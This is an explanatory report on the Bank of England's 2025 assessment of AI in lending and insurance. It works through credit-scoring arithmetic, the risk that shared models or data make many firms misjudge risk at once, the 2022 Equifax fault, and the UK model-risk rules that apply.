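# The Bank of England's 2025 report on AI in lending and insurance decisions

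## What does the report say about AI in lending and insurance?

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* report on artificial intelligence, published on 9 April 2025, assesses how the spread of AI through banks, insurers and markets could affect the stability of the UK financial system. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) wrote the report. Under the *Financial Services Act 2012*, the FPC's main job is to identify, monitor and reduce systemic risks, which threaten the financial system as a whole.

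"Financial Stability in Focus" is a series in which the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) gives its view of one topic. According to the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee* web guide, the committee exists because the 2008 crisis persuaded policymakers that supervising banks one at a time was not enough. It normally has 13 members: six Bank officials, five external members, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and a non-voting member from the Treasury. The FPC can give regulators binding instructions, for instance on how much capital banks must hold against losses, and can make recommendations that regulators must either follow or publicly explain rejecting. The April 2025 edition contains no instructions or recommendations of this kind, so it created no new rules for banks.

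Two regulators oversee financial firms day to day. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of about 1,300 individual firms, according to the Bank's *What is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)?*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is a separate body that regulates how firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

The PRA's concern with single firms is called microprudential, and the FPC's concern with the whole system is called macroprudential. Crockett (2000), then head of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, gave an early definition in the speech *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*. He asked bank supervisors to picture the financial system as a portfolio in which each institution is one security. The microprudential supervisor cares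 about each security separately, while the macroprudential supervisor cares about how the whole portfolio performs. These aims can conflict. Crockett pointed out that it is natural for one bank to tighten its lending standards in a recession, but if all banks do it, the economy weakens further and their existing loans get worse. Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, compared the two approaches in a table that lists institutions' common exposures as "important" for the macroprudential approach and "irrelevant" for the microprudential one. Both Crockett and Borio acknowledged that they drew the distinction more sharply than supervisors do in practice.

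When a bank uses AI in lending, a PRA supervisor wants to know whether that bank's model works. The FPC also wants to know how many other banks would be wrong at the same time if that model failed.

The FPC sorts its concerns about AI into four themes: the core decisions of banks and insurers, trading in financial markets, reliance on a few outside AI suppliers, and cyber attacks. The first theme covers underwriting (deciding whether to take on a borrower or an insured risk, and on what terms) and the related pricing. The committee defines AI broadly, to include both generative models that write text and statistical learning techniques that financial firms have used for a decade or more. The only technique it names in connection with lending is one of the older kind.

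### A loan in four steps

The Bank of England committee found some firms using AI for pre-screening, application scoring, pricing and provisioning, across all classes of lending. It lists these four steps without describing them. They usually work roughly as follows for someone who wants to borrow £10,000.

In pre-screening, which comes before any full application, a lender uses a model to decide whom to send an offer to, or to estimate whether a visitor to its website has a realistic chance of approval. Mistakes at this step are hard to spot because the lender never learns whether the people it passed over would have repaid.

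Application scoring is what most people think of as a credit check. A model uses the application and the borrower's credit record to estimate the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a set period. The lender approves the application if the estimate is well below a cut-off and declines it if the estimate is well above. If the estimate is near the cut-off, a person may review the application.

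The FPC names the gradient-boosted decision tree as the technique used in these decisions. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions with a number at the end of each path. A single tree is crude, so boosting builds many trees in sequence and fits each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones.

In an invented example, a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 50 of whom defaulted within a year. The model starts by estimating a 5% chance of default for everyone. The first tree splits the borrowers by whether they had recently missed a payment on any debt. Of the 200 who had, 26 (13%) defaulted, and of the 800 who had not, 24 (3%) did. The starting estimate was therefore 8 percentage points too low for the first group and 2 points too high for the second. The model makes only part of each correction, because small steps make it less likely to fit quirks of the data.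 If it makes half of each correction, the estimates move to 9% and 4%.

The second tree corrects part of the error left by the first. It splits the borrowers by their debt relative to income. Of the 200 with heavy debts, 80 had also missed a payment. The current estimates imply 12 defaults among the 200, but 20 defaulted. That is a gap of 4 percentage points, and the tree corrects half of it, so the estimate for each borrower with heavy debts rises by 2 points. The same calculation lowers the estimates for the other 800 by half a point.

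| Borrower | Start | After first tree | After second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, light debts | 5% | 4% | 3.5% |
| No missed payment, heavy debts | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| Missed payment, light debts | 5% | 9% | 8.5% |
| Missed payment, heavy debts | 5% | 9% | 11% |

If the person who wants £10,000 has a clean record but heavy debts, her estimated risk of default falls to 4% and then rises to 6%. Each round is F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν·h_m(x), where x is the borrower's data, F the running estimate, h_m the newest tree and ν the step size (one half here). "Gradient" refers to the direction in which changing the estimate reduces the chosen measure of error fastest. If that measure is the squared error, the direction is the gap between outcome and estimate, as above. Working credit models usually adjust the logarithm of the odds of default instead of the percentage, which keeps every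 estimate between 0 and 100%. They may also add up hundreds of trees with several splits in each, and although anyone can read one of those trees, nobody can read the sum.

The lender uses the estimate to set an interest rate. The expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the debt that the lender would fail to recover, times the amount owed. With a 6% probability of default and half the debt lost in a default, the expected loss on a £10,000 loan is £300 over the year. The lender has to earn that much on top of its funding costs, running costs and profit margin. If the model had stopped after the first tree, at 4%, the expected loss would have been £200, and the lender would have underestimated the cost of the loan.

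Provisioning means setting funds aside for the losses a lender expects on loans it has already made. A model updates the estimate as the borrower's circumstances or the economy change. If this borrower's probability of default rises to 10% while she still owes the full sum, the provision rises from £300 to £500 by the same simple calculation, which reduces the lender's profit by £200. If the model is too optimistic, the lender's accounts look better than they should.

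### An insurance premium

Insurers face a similar problem, but the bad outcome is a claim. To price a year of motor cover, an insurer estimates how likely the driver is to claim and how much the claim would cost. A 10% chance of a £4,000 claim means £400 of expected claims, before expenses and margin. In underwriting, the insurer decides whether to offer cover and what to exclude.

When an insurer knows little about a driver, it relies on details such as age, postcode and type of car. Telematics adds data on distance, speed, braking and time of day, collected by a device in the car or a phone. If those data lower the estimated chance of a claim to 7%, expected claims fall to £280. Telematics also produces a lot of data for training AI models. The Bank of England committee notes that telematics is already widespread in motor insurance and cites the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries,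 as saying that other insurance products may increasingly include it.

### How far the use had spread

The FPC says the use of AI in credit risk management was, in aggregate, "still in its infancy", whereas insurers already used AI-based models widely to support pricing and underwriting.

The report doesn't give the number of lenders or insurers that use AI in their core decisions. Its judgement on lending is based on what it calls supervisory intelligence, meaning what supervisors learn in their dealings with firms. The closest thing to a check is the survey that the Bank and the FCA ran in 2024. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 95% of insurers in the survey used AI, the highest share of any sector. But only 19 insurance firms responded, the figure covers AI for any purpose, and international banks were at 94%, so these rates don't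 show that insurers are ahead in their core decisions. The report also gives no reason for the gap between insurers and lenders. One plausible reason is that insurers find out sooner whether a new model is any good, because claims on a one-year motor policy mostly arrive quickly, whereas a loan can take years to go bad.

Evidence from the euro area seems to fit the "infancy" description, since banks' use of AI has grown fast but from a low base. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that European banks' uses of AI, including credit scoring, rose strongly between 2023 and 2024. Ten of the 13 banks that attended workshops with ECB Banking Supervision, the arm of the European Central Bank that oversees large banks, used AI for credit scoring. Those ten made up about 67% of the large banks reporting such uses, which would put the total near fifteen.

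The FPC also cites the 2024 survey's findings on firms' understanding of AI and on its autonomy. Among the 118 firms that responded, 46% of those using or planning to use AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, while 34% said they had a complete understanding. The Bank of England attributed this largely to models bought from outside suppliers, which firms understood less well than the ones they had built. Of all reported uses of AI, 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

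Those percentages describe finance in general and don't show how many loan decisions AI made alone. Operations and IT was the largest area of use, with about 22% of the total, compared with 11% for retail banking and 10% for general insurance. Firms rated 62% of all uses as low in importance. Gradient boosting was by far the most common type of model, at 32% of uses, followed by transformers (the design behind large language models) at 10%. These figures are from 2024. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that the share of responding firms using AI had risen from 75% to 86% in the 2026 survey, though the regulators cautioned that differences between the surveys limit direct comparison.

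### What a firm stands to gain, and what can go wrong

The FPC expects AI to bring real gains in lending and insurance. Lenders that can use more kinds of data, including unstructured data such as text, might recognise a creditworthy small company that a conventional score would turn down. Insurers could fit cover and price more closely to the customer. Both could measure their own risks more accurately. The committee describes these benefits cautiously, saying only that AI "could, in principle" widen access to finance, and it doesn't quantify them. The one large figure it quotes on benefits is an estimate by the consultancy Accenture of productivity gains of up to 30% over 15 years. That estimate covers generative AI across banking, insurance and capital markets, and has little bearing on whether borrowers would get better loans.

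Closer tailoring also leaves some customers worse off. Telematics data that cut one driver's premium will raise another's, as they should if the model is right. But if the data are biased or the model is badly calibrated, some customers pay too much or cannot get the product. The Bank of England committee adds that such decisions could lead to legal challenges and compensation, and that it would be difficult to establish who is liable for a model's decisions.

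The report's other concerns are about how well firms understand and control their models. Advanced models can be opaque, so a firm may see an estimate without being able to explain it. In the 2024 survey, 81% of firms using AI used some method of explanation, and 64% used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. For the borrower above, this method would attribute minus 1 percentage point to her clean record and plus 2 to her debts, which takes the average of 5% to her 6%. This breakdown is useful, but it doesn't show whether 6% is correct.

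Another concern is that some models keep learning from new data, so the model a bank runs in June is not quite the one it tested in January. This was mostly a worry about the future, because a boosted-tree model doesn't change until somebody retrains it, and automation with dynamic models accounted for only 2% of uses in 2024. Poor data were a more immediate problem. The committee warns that the scale of the data behind AI models makes it harder to check that the data are relevant, sound and free of bias. Firms seem to agree, since four of the five risks they rated highest in the survey concerned data.

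Without proper testing and controls, these weaknesses could together lead to financial risk-taking that, in the FPC's words, "is not properly understood at the time". Suppose the lender's 1,000 records all come from calm years, and in harder times borrowers with heavy debts default at 12%, double the model's estimate. The lender has priced in a £300 loss but will lose £600. Its low price also attracts more of these borrowers, because competitors with better estimates quote them higher rates. The bank's internal reports still look healthy because they use the same 6% estimate. Rules on model risk are meant to catch such errors early. A lender that is alone in its mistake can also take its competitors' higher rates as a warning, but it loses that warning if they have made the same mistake.

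## How could one shared flaw lead many firms to misjudge risk at once?

In the Bank of England committee's scenario, many firms rely on the same open-source model components or data libraries, which contain an undetected error or bias. The firms therefore misjudge a risk, misprice credit and lend to the wrong borrowers. Eventually several systemic firms, whose trouble would spread to the rest of the financial system, make losses at the same time. They then cut lending, or a loss of confidence spreads the trouble to other firms. The Bank of England doesn't say how likely this is.

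Several things have to go wrong before one shared flaw leads many firms to misjudge risk. First, the shared component has to affect their estimates. Open-source software for boosted trees contains a procedure for fitting a model but no information about borrowers, so two lenders that run it on different loan records get different models. A bug could still mislead both, for instance by treating every missing debt figure as zero. But shared data seem a more likely cause, because they bring the same wrong facts into every model.

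The error also has to be in the same direction for many borrowers. If a model's estimate of default risk is 3 percentage points too low for half of them and 3 points too high for the rest, the lender misprices individual loans, but its total losses are roughly as expected. The error also has to last long enough for lenders to make many underpriced loans before defaults expose the problem.

Even then, the losses have to be large relative to the capital banks hold against unexpected losses, and a mistake in one small product wouldn't cause losses that large. Finally, borrowers suffer a credit squeeze only if other lenders don't replace the lost credit. Lenders with sound models could take over the business of a few damaged competitors, but not if most of the market has made the same mistake.

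### Ten lenders, with invented numbers

Suppose ten lenders each hold £10 billion of loans and lose half of the amount owed in every default. The error in each lender's estimate of its default rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so the estimate falls within 2 points of the true rate about two times in three. Underestimating the rate by 2 points leads to £200 million of unexpected defaults and £100 million of unexpected losses. The standard deviation of each lender's unexpected loss, s, is therefore £100 million. For n such lenders, if the correlation between any two lenders' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of their total unexpected loss is s√(n(1+(n−1)ρ)).

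| Lenders' errors | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | £316 million |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | £742 million |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | £1 billion |

Each lender's risk estimates are equally accurate in all three rows. The total is smaller when errors are independent because better-than-expected results at some lenders tend to offset worse-than-expected results at others.

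Suppose that each lender can absorb a surprise loss of £200 million before it has to cut lending. If errors follow a normal distribution, each lender has a 2.3% chance of exceeding that limit. With independent errors, there is a 21% chance that at least one lender exceeds it, and practically no chance that all ten do. With identical errors, there is a 2.3% chance that all ten exceed it and a 97.7% chance that none does. Sharing a model therefore makes it less likely that any lender exceeds the limit, but if one does, they all do. A supervisor who examines one lender at a time finds the same 2.3% chance in both cases.

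Independent errors can also cause losses, because borrowers look for the cheapest quote. Suppose the ten lenders make independent errors about each type of borrower, and every borrower compares all ten quotes. The cheapest quote tends to come from the lender that has underestimated the risk most. On average, the lowest of ten independent estimates is about 1.54 standard deviations too low, which is 3.1 percentage points here. Across £100 billion of loans, that adds up to about £1.5 billion of losses that the lenders didn't price in.

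Economists call this the winner's curse. The effect is bigger than the £1 billion in the table, but easier to guard against. The loans a lender wins keep turning out worse than it estimated, so it learns to add a margin. Real borrowers rarely compare ten quotes, which shrinks the effect further. Identical errors give lenders no such warning, because their estimates are right on average until a year when all of them are wrong together.

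### The Equifax fault of 2022

A shared data error reached US lenders in 2022. Equifax is one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies, which collect people's borrowing records and supply lenders with scores. In a statement on 2 August, Equifax (2022) attributed the error to a coding issue on an old server that it was planning to replace. The issue affected how the company calculated some scores from 17 March to 6 April, but did not change the information in people's credit reports.

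Accounts of the damage vary. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) reported that about 12% of scores may have contained errors. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren to Equifax cited a big bank that had received wrong scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average change of 8 points, and a large car-loan company with several thousand applicants whose scores had changed by 25 points or more. Singhal (2022), in *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*, reported that the company hadn't said how many people the error affected. Equifax's own assessment, given in a separate notice, was that most scores hadn't moved, that fewer than 300,000 people had a change of 25 points or more, and that only a small number may have received a different credit decision.

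A fault at one supplier, Equifax, affected many lenders' decisions at once, and Equifax was still telling lenders about it in late May, seven weeks after the fix. It wasn't an AI failure, but it supports the first step in the chain of events that the Bank of England committee describes.

The case offers little evidence about the rest of the chain. An average swing of 8 points could mean the scores were mostly too high or mostly too low, or a mix of both, in which case the errors would partly cancel out within a loan book. Three weeks of applications is also a small part of any lender's business. Equifax could recalculate the correct scores once it had found the bug, but if a model has learned a wrong relationship from its data, there is no correct version to compare it with until borrowers start to default.

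### The comparison with 2008

The Bank of England says this type of scenario occurred in the 2008 crisis, when the collective mispricing of risk partly fuelled a debt bubble. It adds that securitisation, which turns bundles of loans into tradable bonds, had transformed the risk. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) quotes a similar comparison by the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale: "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

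The parallel with the US mortgage crisis is good for the consequences of a shared mistake but weaker for its cause. Many large firms were wrong about mortgages, took losses together and lent less. Their mistake was largely a belief that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, and firms didn't need common software to believe that. Many mortgage lenders also had little reason to check, because they sold their loans to investors.

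*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents in markets, lists the standard ways a financial system gets into trouble. Many institutions may be exposed to the same shock, distress may spread through the links between them, or debt and crowded positions may build up and then unwind abruptly. All of these happened in 2008. A flaw in shared lending models would expose many banks to the same shock, but the size of the crisis would still depend on how much they had borrowed and from whom. The events of 2008 are therefore strong evidence that collective mispricing can do enormous damage, but they give only weak support to the idea that AI will cause it.

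### Experiments with shared models

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can do harm even without a hidden flaw or an economic shock. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

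If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the next name on the same list. Its own evaluator would give it an independent ranking. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the second firm's own first choice is on average better than the shared list's second choice. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that both firms will choose, even though together they would hire better people if neither used it.

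The result carries over to lending only in part. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention loans as a motivating case, but a bank can lend to thousands of people and rarely loses its second choice entirely because a competitor moved first. The harm also disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since firms using a perfect ranking would hire the best two candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on how much welfare could be lost in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare".

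The Bank of England warns that shared weaknesses could leave some households or businesses without a service. This can happen even if no bank loses money. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of shared failure by dividing how often every model fails the same person by how often that would happen by chance. For example, if two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, both would wrongly refuse the same 1% if their errors were independent. If both in fact wrongly refuse the same 4%, the measure is 4.

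On three datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that training models on shared data reliably raised this measure. They expected the same from shared foundation models, which are large pre-trained systems that users adapt to their own tasks, but the results were mixed and depended a lot on how the model was adapted. Training a simple classifier on top of the foundation model made failures more alike than retraining the model itself did. These results suggest that, in lending, a shared data source is more of a concern than shared software.

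The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the vendor's models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. When the researchers ran applicants through every model, they found that people would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the rate of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, whereas 10 would be enough if the decisions were independent. No applicant was rejected by every model. Some shared rejection remained even though the vendor trained a separate model for each client on that client's own employees, which resembles what a supplier of credit models might do.

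Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of such exclusion and warn against relying on a quick analogy with crops that a single disease can wipe out. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem, so the two sides of this debate overlap.

Using different suppliers may help less than firms would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

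Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, though some of them may have been unsuitable. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would be 0.3%. In a related simulation, firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

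The study tested language models on exam questions and CVs, so the 60% figure isn't direct evidence about boosted trees that predict default. The finding about accuracy is still a problem for the FPC, because if models become more alike as they improve, lenders could make similar mistakes even without sharing a supplier.

### How alike would lenders' errors be?

The strongest reason for doubt is that lenders don't currently share their models much. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes credit modelling as highly decentralised, with each institution building its own models, often for very similar problems. Lenders also have private repayment records and different customers, and may define default differently. Even equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) calls the "Rashomon effect".

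This variety protects borrowers better than it protects the system. If one lender refuses an applicant by mistake, another may accept her. But disagreements about individuals mostly average out over a large loan book, so they do little to offset a shared error about the whole population. Two lenders that trained their models on data from the same calm decade could disagree about which of their borrowers will default, yet both underestimate how many will default in a recession. Having its own private data wouldn't protect a lender from this error if the data came from the same period. The Bank of England also points out that firms that build models in-house may still get their large datasets from outside aggregators.

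Tabular foundation models could also change the decentralised arrangement. These are pre-trained systems for data in rows and columns, which a lender can apply to its own records instead of building a model from scratch. The 2026 review found them competitive for credit risk, but warned that they could concentrate knowledge and data among a few providers and make shared weaknesses more important. It added that common models wouldn't produce comparable risk estimates while institutions differ in their data and definitions, which suggests some variety would remain.

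The other argument for sharing a model is better accuracy. If the ten invented lenders' errors used to be independent, a shared model would have to reduce the typical miss from 2 percentage points to about 0.6 to keep the standard deviation of total losses at £316 million. If the old errors already had a correlation of 0.5, a reduction to about 1.5 points would be enough to keep the standard deviation from rising. The Bank of England report doesn't estimate the correlation, but lenders have long used the same credit agencies and operated in the same economy, so 0.5 is probably closer to the truth than zero. That makes the case against shared models weaker than a comparison with full independence suggests.

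Direct evidence on AI in lending markets is thin. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026) simulates AI agents as borrowers, so it tests shared behaviour but not credit models. Fifteen agents, built on three small language models, repeatedly chose between borrowing more, repaying and doing nothing. In some markets every agent saw these options in the same order, while in matching markets the order varied between agents.

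The order in which borrowing and repayment were listed carried no useful information, yet it affected debt across whole markets. Markets where borrowing was listed first ended with 58% more debt than those where repayment was listed first. In a hypothetical fall in the price of the collateral, they also had about four times the write-offs, because their higher debt left more borrowers owing more than their collateral was worth. One of the three model families made 86% of the credit-funded purchases and another didn't trade at all, so the number of models in use overstated the variety of decisions. The result shows how a trivial shared feature can affect everyone at once, though real lenders use different models and face different rules.

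International bodies have raised similar concerns, though often about trading or suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that common models and data could increase correlations in "trading, lending, and pricing". Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the board to go further. In its *Response to Consultation*, the group argued that correlated models are a major risk separate from the concentration of suppliers, and that good practice within each firm is "necessary but not sufficient". The arithmetic above supports the point about individual firms, but the group's main example is a crypto trading crash that happened within an hour, far faster than bad loans build up.

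*The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024), from the European Central Bank (ECB), said that widespread adoption might increase herding and market correlation. The ECB's newer work puts more weight on suppliers. An ECB paper of 18 November found that using the same technology could expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also lists heavy reliance on a few outside providers among the operational risks. An outage at such a provider would be obvious within minutes, whereas a shared error in credit estimates might stay hidden until the loans went bad.

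### The same flaw in insurance

The Bank of England committee describes this scenario only for credit, so the insurance version here is an inference. Suppose many motor insurers buy driving scores from one supplier, and the scores put a group's chance of a claim at 7% when it is 10%. With an average claim of £4,000, the insurers would undercharge by £120 per policy, or £120 million across a million policies.

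Motor claims arrive quickly, so insurers would probably spot the error sooner than lenders would, and they could raise premiums at the next renewal. Unlike banks, motor insurers also hold no deposits that customers could withdraw in a panic. The greater danger may be that people lose cover. UK law requires drivers to have insurance, and mortgage lenders usually insist on buildings insurance. Even if no insurer lost money, a model used by every insurer that overstated the risk in the same streets could make it hard for people there to drive or buy a home.

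Slow or rare claims are more dangerous for the insurers themselves. In 1693, French ships attacked a merchant fleet that much of London's young insurance market had covered, and 33 underwriters went bankrupt (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019, *A simulation of the insurance industry*). Modern catastrophe insurers rely on models from a few vendors. In a Bermuda survey that the paper cites, the share of firms using only one vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017.

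The simulation let insurers choose from one or more imperfect catastrophe models, then exposed them to random disasters. With fewer models available, the industry had more defaults, more unpaid claims and lower profits. Using a variety of models could therefore benefit the industry even if one vendor's model were better than the rest, because firms with different errors might survive a disaster that bankrupted the others. Reinsurance, which insurers buy to pass on part of their largest losses, reduced the problem without removing it. It also created a new way for failures to spread, since an insurer can fail if its reinsurer doesn't pay.

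## Which rules bear on these models, and where do they stop?

For AI in lending and insurance, the Bank of England committee relies on firms' own controls and on existing rules about models, data, governance and the treatment of customers. For details it refers readers to the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022), a discussion paper that the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published to explain how their rules applied to AI and to ask what might need to change. It also refers them to FS2/23, which summarised the responses.

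*The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI*, a letter to ministers from two deputy governors of the Bank, Breeden and Woods (2026), reports that many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to the safe adoption of AI. Respondents did suggest guidance that regulators could keep up to date, and closer coordination between regulators in the UK and abroad. They also worried about firms' growing use of outside models and data. This concern is the closest to the problem of shared flaws. A firm has little means of knowing whether its competitors are making the same mistake, though it can easily tell when a rule gets in its way.

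### Five principles, applied to one credit model

The most relevant measure for large banks is the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, which the FPC's report doesn't name. It took effect in May 2024 and covers every kind of model, including AI. As a supervisory statement, it sets out what the PRA expects of banks but is not itself a binding rule.

It would apply to the boosted-tree model described earlier, which gave a borrower with a clean record and heavy debts a 6% chance of default. All 1,000 of the model's training records came from calm years.

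The first principle is identification and risk classification. The bank lists the model in an inventory, along with its purpose, limitations and the range of data behind it. Here the entry should make clear that the data include no recession. The bank then assigns the model to a tier, based on how much depends on it and how complex it is, and applies stricter checks to models in higher tiers. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for bank risk officers, described inventories that contradicted the firms' own policies. For example, a policy might rate all AI models as at least medium in complexity while the inventory lists them as low.

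Governance comes second. The board decides how much model risk it will accept. It might, for example, require a review whenever defaults exceed the forecast by more than 1 percentage point. It also makes a senior manager responsible for the whole system of controls. Directors should understand the limits of the most important models well enough to challenge the results.

Under the third principle, on development and use, the model's developers have to show that their data represent the bank's borrowers. They should test the model against outcomes from various economic conditions and against plausible future conditions. This model would fail because its records contain no bad years. The developers could look for older data or build a "challenger" model differently. If the challenger estimated a 12% default rate for borrowers with heavy debts in a downturn, the bank would know not to rely on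 the 6% estimate.

The fourth principle is independent validation. People who didn't build the model and have no stake in its approval check its data, theory, code and results, both before and after launch. The PRA slides describe several ways this can go wrong with AI. For example, developers commonly test the model on records they held back, but if those records come from the same calm years as the training data, the model will pass without being tested in harder conditions.

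The slides also warn that popular explanation methods, including Shapley values, are likely to mislead when a model's inputs are correlated. They are correlated in this example, where 40% of the borrowers who had missed a payment also had heavy debts, compared with 15% of the others. The PRA added that a check every six months may not be enough for models that update themselves.

The last principle covers what a bank does when a model performs badly. If the validators think 6% is too low, the bank can override the model and use, say, 9%. That raises the expected loss on a £10,000 loan from £300 to £450. The bank should record its reasons, have someone independent review the change, and decide when to remove it. For AI models, the PRA suggested that banks consider having an approved fallback model ready and, in extreme cases, a kill switch.

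A bank that followed these principles would probably catch the flaw in this example, since anyone who compared the dates of the records with the last recession would see it. A subtle error in purchased data would be much harder to find.

### Which firms the principles cover

SS1/23 covers UK banks, building societies and some large investment firms, but only if they have the PRA's permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A bank with that permission must apply the principles to all its models, including any credit score it buys. Other banks may follow them voluntarily. When the PRA published the policy, Deloitte's *From Principle to Practice* noted that the regulator would clarify later how the policy would apply to those banks. Non-bank lenders are also outside the scope of SS1/23, although the Bank of England report mentions them among the lenders that might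 use new kinds of data.

The PRA also excluded insurers from SS1/23. They must instead follow Solvency UK, which includes general requirements on governance and risk management. An insurer that calculates its capital requirement with its own model has to validate that model, but a motor insurer's pricing model is usually separate from its capital model. Solvency UK also requires an insurer's actuaries to give an opinion on its overall underwriting policy. This check is broader but less detailed than the one SS1/23 requires for a bank's credit model.

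In April 2026, the PRA extended the principles in SS1/23 to the models banks use in stress tests, as Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*. This change wasn't specific to AI. The 2025 slides offered "current thinking" on AI but didn't change the text of SS1/23. Breeden and Woods wrote that they intended to build on the principles during 2026.

The Bank of England (2026) held discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025, and most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. Several said that traditional validation, in which firms try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, would become unsustainable as generative AI and AI agents spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring results. That makes sense for a customer-service chatbot, whose mistakes can show up the same day, but it is less reassuring for a loan model,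 because a bank may make thousands more loans before it finds out whether borrowers repay.

### Who answers for a model

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators approve the appointment of a financial firm's most senior managers, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can act against the manager if they can show that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

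SS1/23 connects this regime to models. The manager responsible for a bank's model risk controls should be the most senior person responsible for the risks its models create, likely the chief risk officer in a large bank. Each model has an owner, who is accountable for its performance. The senior manager therefore doesn't have to understand every tree in a credit model, but should be able to show that competent people tested it and that the bank acted on what they found.

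A bank keeps this responsibility when it buys the model from a vendor. The PRA expects the bank to make sure that the vendor's validation meets the bank's own standards, and that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant to the bank's customers. The bank also has to compare the model's predictions with what its own borrowers later do. It can do this without seeing the vendor's code, but only after enough loans have had time to go bad.

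The other checks depend on what the vendor will disclose. In its 2025 work with about 140 firms, the FCA found it was a "challenge" to judge whether a supplier's use of AI fits a firm's own risk framework, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). The problem affects important systems. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) takes its 53% figure from the regulators' latest survey.

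Requiring a person to approve each decision may not solve this, because a loan officer who sees only a score of 6% has no good way to tell that it should be 12%. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have suggested that overall accountability matters more than this kind of approval.

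### Customers, redress and liability

The FCA's rules on the treatment of customers apply to both lenders and insurers. The main one here is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the FCA has issued no new rules for AI and applies this duty and the senior managers regime instead. Under equality law, a model that isn't given an applicant's race can still disadvantage one group unlawfully if it relies on something closely related to race, such as postcode.

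Bad calibration can be expensive even when every borrower repays. Suppose a model estimates a group's default risk at 8% when it is 6%, and the lender charges customers for the difference. Each customer with a £10,000 loan pays about £100 a year too much. If 100,000 customers overpay for five years and the lender has to refund them, it owes £50 million before interest.

Other lenders with the same model could face the same claims, so a shared flaw can cause losses through redress as well as defaults. British banks have paid tens of billions of pounds to customers who were mis-sold payment protection insurance. Those cases did not involve AI, but they show how much firms can owe when many of them treat customers badly in the same way.

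Liability is hard to assign because several companies may have contributed to one decision. A wrongly refused borrower would normally complain to the lender, which made the decision. The lender might blame the vendor that built the model, and the vendor might blame a credit agency's data or the cut-off the lender chose. The Bank of England report describes work by public bodies and firms on guidance for dividing tasks between suppliers and clients, for example by stating which of them manages the data. Such guidance could prevent some disputes, but it doesn't settle who must compensate a customer.

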